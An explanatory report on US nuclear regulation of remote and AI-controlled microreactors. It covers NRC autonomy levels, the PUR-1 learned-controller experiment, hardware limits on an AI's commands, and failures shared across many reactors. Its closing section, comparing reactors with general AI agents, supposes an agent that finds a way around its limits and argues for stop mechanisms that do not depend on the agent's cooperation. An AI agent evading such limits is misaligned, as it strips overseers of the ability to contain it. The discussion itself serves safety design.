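These findings depend on the rules that Oncken and colleagues assessed, which were Parts 50 and 52 and the proposed version of Part 53. The NRC proposed Part 57 about nine months later. *Remote Operation Feasibility of the MARVEL Microreactor* (Oncken and Eggers, 2026), presented in April 2026, uses the same classes to assess a reactor under construction at the Idaho laboratory.

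The proposed Part 57 would require a remote crew to be able to shut the reactor down immediately, so it could matter a great deal whether the shutdown command can go on a Class 2 list or counts as Class 5 control of safety-related equipment.

### What if the reactor doesn't need anyone to act?

Developers can reply that these problems matter little if a reactor stays safe without human action. A confused operator might cut off a customer's electricity, but the plant's safety wouldn't depend on that operator. Hughes Green and colleagues partly agree. They think the NRC could limit its human-factors review if a plant had no important human actions.

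This is a strong reply for the accidents the developer has analysed, provided an operator can't disable the plant's natural or automatic protection by mistake. A company can show this more easily if it gives the remote crew only a few commands.

A lost communication link could prevent remote operators from acting when a plant needs them. Hughes Green and colleagues report that, for this reason, NRC staff were still considering whether a safety analysis should "credit" remote actions, meaning rely on them to keep an accident within limits. This question is separate from whether a remote crew may run the plant during normal operation.

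The staff continued discussions with industry in September 2025, when they met the Nuclear Energy Institute about its draft white paper on remote operation under Parts 50 and 52, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025). The NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include an April 2026 report with recommendations for guidance on remote operation. In July, Morrow and Hughes Green described that report as support for future guidance and announced no decision on crediting remote actions.

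Either decision would cause problems for developers whose reactors need human action, so remote operation is easiest to justify for reactors that depend least on their operators. If the NRC refuses credit, a plant that needs human action must keep someone close enough to perform it, or automate the task. If the NRC allows credit, the remote crew would probably need control over equipment in Class 4 or 5, which Oncken and colleagues think is likely infeasible under current security rules.

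Unforeseen events are harder to deal with. A developer's analysis can show that nobody has to act, but it covers only the events the developer thought of. The NRC wants to let operators depart from licence conditions in an emergency for the same reason. Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish operators who can only shut the plant down from those who may have to intervene in a highly autonomous plant when something unexpected happens.

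An operator who can only shut the plant down needs relatively little information and can practise that one action. But if the reactor has already shut down and its heat isn't escaping, the operator can do nothing more from a distance. An operator who is expected to improvise needs detailed readings, more commands and a good understanding of what the automation has done. The extra commands create more opportunities for error and must also be secured, and the operator may never have used them in a real emergency.

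The company could instead send a team to the site. If the plant can stay safe for days without help, a three-hour drive may be acceptable. But in an event that nobody has analysed, the team wouldn't know how much time it had.

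## What changes if an AI system controls the reactor?

A reactor doesn't need AI to be autonomous. Hughes Green and colleagues count machine learning as one kind of automation, alongside ordinary automatic safety systems, and note that a reactor's physics can also make it more autonomous. For example, a plant can cool itself without a pump, a computer or a person if rising warm air carries away the reactor's heat.

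Developers might still want an AI system to run such a plant efficiently, by matching its output to demand or smoothing out small changes in power. The NRC needs to know whether the AI would also have to keep the plant safe.

### The NRC's levels of AI and autonomy

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261), published in May 2023, has a provisional scale with five levels:

| Level | Name | What the AI does |
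|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Insight | Helps people with tasks such as optimisation, without affecting plant safety, security or control |
| 2 | Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control, which a person checks and carries out |
| 3 | Operation | Makes such decisions and acts on them while a person supervises |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight |

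An AI system that advised an operator to lower the power would be at Level 2. If it lowered the power itself while the operator watched, it would be at Level 3. The NRC says higher levels may need closer scrutiny, but the scale isn't a legal requirement.

The plan uses "autonomous" more narrowly than Hughes Green and colleagues do. Under the plan, a system is automated if it follows rules that people wrote in advance, such as shutting the reactor down at a set temperature. It is autonomous if training on data determines both when it acts and what it does. A reactor that shut down and cooled itself through physics alone would therefore be at Level 0, even if nobody ever had to intervene.

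The levels describe how much the AI does without people, but not how much harm it could cause. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), covers both. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system has little autonomy, but an unnoticed mistake could be serious, so people need to check its work thoroughly, and they have time to do so. If an AI system controls the reactor directly, people may not have time to check, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage when it fails.

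The three regulators had strong reasons to prefer the second option. They knew of no way to calculate how likely an AI component was to fail, and they thought most AI systems would be too complex for testing alone to give much assurance. They also noted that engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology, which may not be AI.

### Gaps in the existing rules

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 guides to meeting them. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight categories of potential gap, affecting 71 guides. For example, some guides imply that a person will do a task by hand, and some testing programmes might leave out AI.

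Some NRC guidance covers keeping control rooms fit for people, with clean air and low radiation. If a plant ran without people, the NRC could refocus this guidance on protecting equipment, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

The NRC working group preferred to fill the gaps with new guidance. Dennis listed new rulemaking among the group's least preferred options, along with relying on professional societies' AI standards, which didn't readily address the gaps. In November 2026 the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order issued on 29 September, according to its *Super Intelligence* page.

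The NRC has also rehearsed a review of an AI system. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock application for a system that monitors equipment for purifying liquid sodium, a coolant used in some reactors. The software compares sensor readings with a physics model and ranks the faults most likely to explain any difference. Argonne National Laboratory prepared the application, and Sandia National Laboratories developed the method for evaluating it.

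The reviewers asked how the developers had separated training data from test data, what would happen if a sensor failed, and how the plant would decide when to recalibrate the model. Vilim and colleagues concluded that the most accurate model might not produce the safest system. They left it to future work to derive the required accuracy from the model's effect on safety. The exercise is useful preparation for reviewing an AI controller, but the software only diagnosed faults.

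### An AI system adjusts a real reactor

In July 2026, researchers announced that an AI system had remotely adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team first used a conventional control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score.

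Computers in Idaho calculated how far to move an auxiliary control rod to reduce small fluctuations and hold the power steady. A cloud service in Virginia helped connect the computers to the reactor. The system did this without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand, but the laboratory's announcement does not include figures for how closely it held the power to its target.

The reactor's own safety systems could overrule the AI throughout. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same auxiliary rod. The rod has a small effect on the reactor, and its controller is separate from the system that runs the main rods. Data can leave the main system, but the AI's commands go only to the auxiliary rod.

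The experiment shows that a learned controller can adjust a real reactor from hundreds of miles away, but not that it could safely start the reactor, shut it down or handle an accident. Oncken and colleagues point out that an autonomous system becomes a form of remote operation if it depends on computers outside the site, so the company has to secure those computers and the connection accordingly.

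Chatzidakis (2026), who works on PUR-1, describes a more elaborate design for semi-autonomous control. One model identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running steadily. Fixed rules then limit the available actions, and a second model predicts the result of each one. The software rejects any action whose predicted result would break a safety limit, scores the rest and chooses the best.

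The fixed rules offer stronger protection than the predictions, because they still work when the model is wrong. Theos and colleagues' simulation of PUR-1, for example, differed from the measured power by an average of 9.2 percent over a full operating cycle. A controller that relied on similar predictions would need to operate well within its limits.

### Learned controllers in simulated microreactors

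Researchers have tested AI on more demanding tasks in simulation. In a study led by the University of Michigan, several controllers trained by machine learning worked together to run a model of the Holos-Quad microreactor. They changed its power by turning eight drums at the edge of the core, which absorb more or fewer neutrons depending on how far they are turned.

The American Nuclear Society's *NERS publishes report on machine learning and microreactors* says this approach had advantages over both a single learned controller and a standard industrial controller, which corrects an error based on its size, duration and rate of change. The researchers said their system would need extensive validation in more realistic conditions before commercial use.

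According to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), several studies have found that learned controllers follow changes in power better than standard controllers with fixed settings. This supports using AI for efficient operation, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because a controller can perform better on average and still make a rare, serious mistake.

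### Can the safety case leave out the AI?

Parts 53 and 57 relax the requirements for operators when a plant can stay within its safety limits without human action. A developer could similarly argue for relaxed requirements on an AI controller when the plant can stay within those limits without it. If the worst accident would give a dose of 0.2 rem with the controller switched off, the NRC might not need to decide how far to trust the controller.

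This would avoid the difficult technical problem of guaranteeing that a learned controller is safe. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026), a study of learned controllers that adjust a large reactor's output to match demand, notes that statistical learning theory is hard to use for this purpose.

However, the argument works only if the safety analysis relies on neither people nor the AI. The proposed Part 57 test is whether an *operator* has to act. Suppose a plant would give a dose of 3 rem unless a backup cooling valve opened, and the developer put a learned controller in charge of the valve. No operator would have to act, so the plant might count as operator-independent, even though its safety depended on the AI.

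The NRC would presumably review that controller as safety equipment and would have to judge how likely it was to fail. The developer could avoid this by using a simple temperature switch to open the valve instead. The AI could still run the plant from day to day, but the safety case wouldn't rely on it.

### Wrong commands

Analysing the plant with the AI switched off shows what happens if the controller does nothing. The developer also has to consider the most harmful commands the AI could send. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest using conventional systems to limit an AI system's outputs, so that even an unexpected command stays within a safe range.

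Engineers can calculate such a limit for a control rod. Most neutrons appear almost instantly when atoms split, but a few appear later, and these delayed neutrons keep changes in power slow enough to control. Theos and colleagues put the delayed share at about 0.75 percent for PUR-1. If a controller increased the reactor's reactivity (its tendency to gain power) by more than that, the power could surge in a fraction of a second.

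Suppose instead that the AI can move only one rod, which can add at most 0.1 percent. For a reactor that starts at steady power, the standard equation is approximately:

ρ = Σ βᵢ / (1 + λᵢT)

ρ is the added reactivity, and T is the time the power takes to grow about 2.7-fold. The delayed neutrons fall into six groups, each with its own share (βᵢ) and decay rate (λᵢ). With Theos and colleagues' figures for PUR-1, T is about 55 seconds, so the power would double roughly every 40 seconds after a small initial jump. An automatic shutdown system would have plenty of time to respond, no matter how bad the AI's choice was.

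The limit holds only if the AI can't reach the other rods or disable the shutdown system, and it doesn't cover indirect effects. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine might then fail more often and force the reactor to shut down, which would put extra demands on the safety systems even though the AI never sent the reactor a command.

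### The same fault in many reactors

A company with many identical reactors would probably want to use the same AI model in all of them. The three regulators warn that a shared AI system could fail at several sites for the same reason.

Suppose a company has 50 reactors, and each controller has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the company will average 50 failures per century, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a billion. If the failures all come from one shared flaw, the average is the same, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that all 50 controllers will fail together.

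If none of the reactors needs its controller to stay safe, the main result would be a large power cut, which could still endanger an isolated village or a hospital. If the reactors do need their controllers, emergency teams might have to respond to accidents at many sites at once. An analysis that considers each plant separately could miss this.

### Changes after approval

An AI model may also become less reliable as the plant changes. Theos and colleagues found that checking a model before use isn't enough, because conditions can move outside the range its training data covers. Engineers then need to check it against new data and may have to retrain it. Retraining can introduce new faults, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

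The effect of updating the AI model depends on what the NRC approved. If the safety case holds for any command the AI can send, a new version doesn't undermine it. If the case relies on how the old version behaved in tests, the company needs to test the new version too. A company that wants to make frequent software updates therefore has another reason to put the limits on the AI's commands in separate equipment.

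### Do the same ideas apply to other AI agents?

The NRC's work covers nuclear uses, so applying it to general-purpose AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, is an inference. The most useful idea is probably to limit the possible damage before relying on the agent's judgement. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, and its payment system allows at most 100 refunds a day of up to $50 each. Whatever the agent decides, the shop can't lose more than $5,000 a day in refunds, as long as the agent can't change those limits.

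The shop would also benefit from naming a person responsible for the agent. Even an operator-independent reactor would have licensed staff under Part 57. In *Licensing Challenges Associated with Autonomous Control*, Belles and Muhlheim (2018) expected people to be able to direct the goals of any autonomous reactor controller, and wanted the controller to report what it was about to do and why.

That person would need a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on its cooperation. Someone should approve changes to the agent's permissions as well as to the model. If the shop raised the refund limit to $5,000, the possible loss would grow a hundredfold even though the agent was the same.

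The comparison with a reactor is much weaker for an agent that can write and run its own code, spend money freely or persuade people to act for it. A reactor contains a known amount of fuel, and engineers can calculate how its heat and radiation would spread. Nobody can make a similar calculation for everything such an agent might do. The agent might also find a way around its limits, and stopping it wouldn't undo what it had already done.

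If an AI agent is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that protection could weaken as models improve, whereas new software doesn't change how much fuel a reactor contains.
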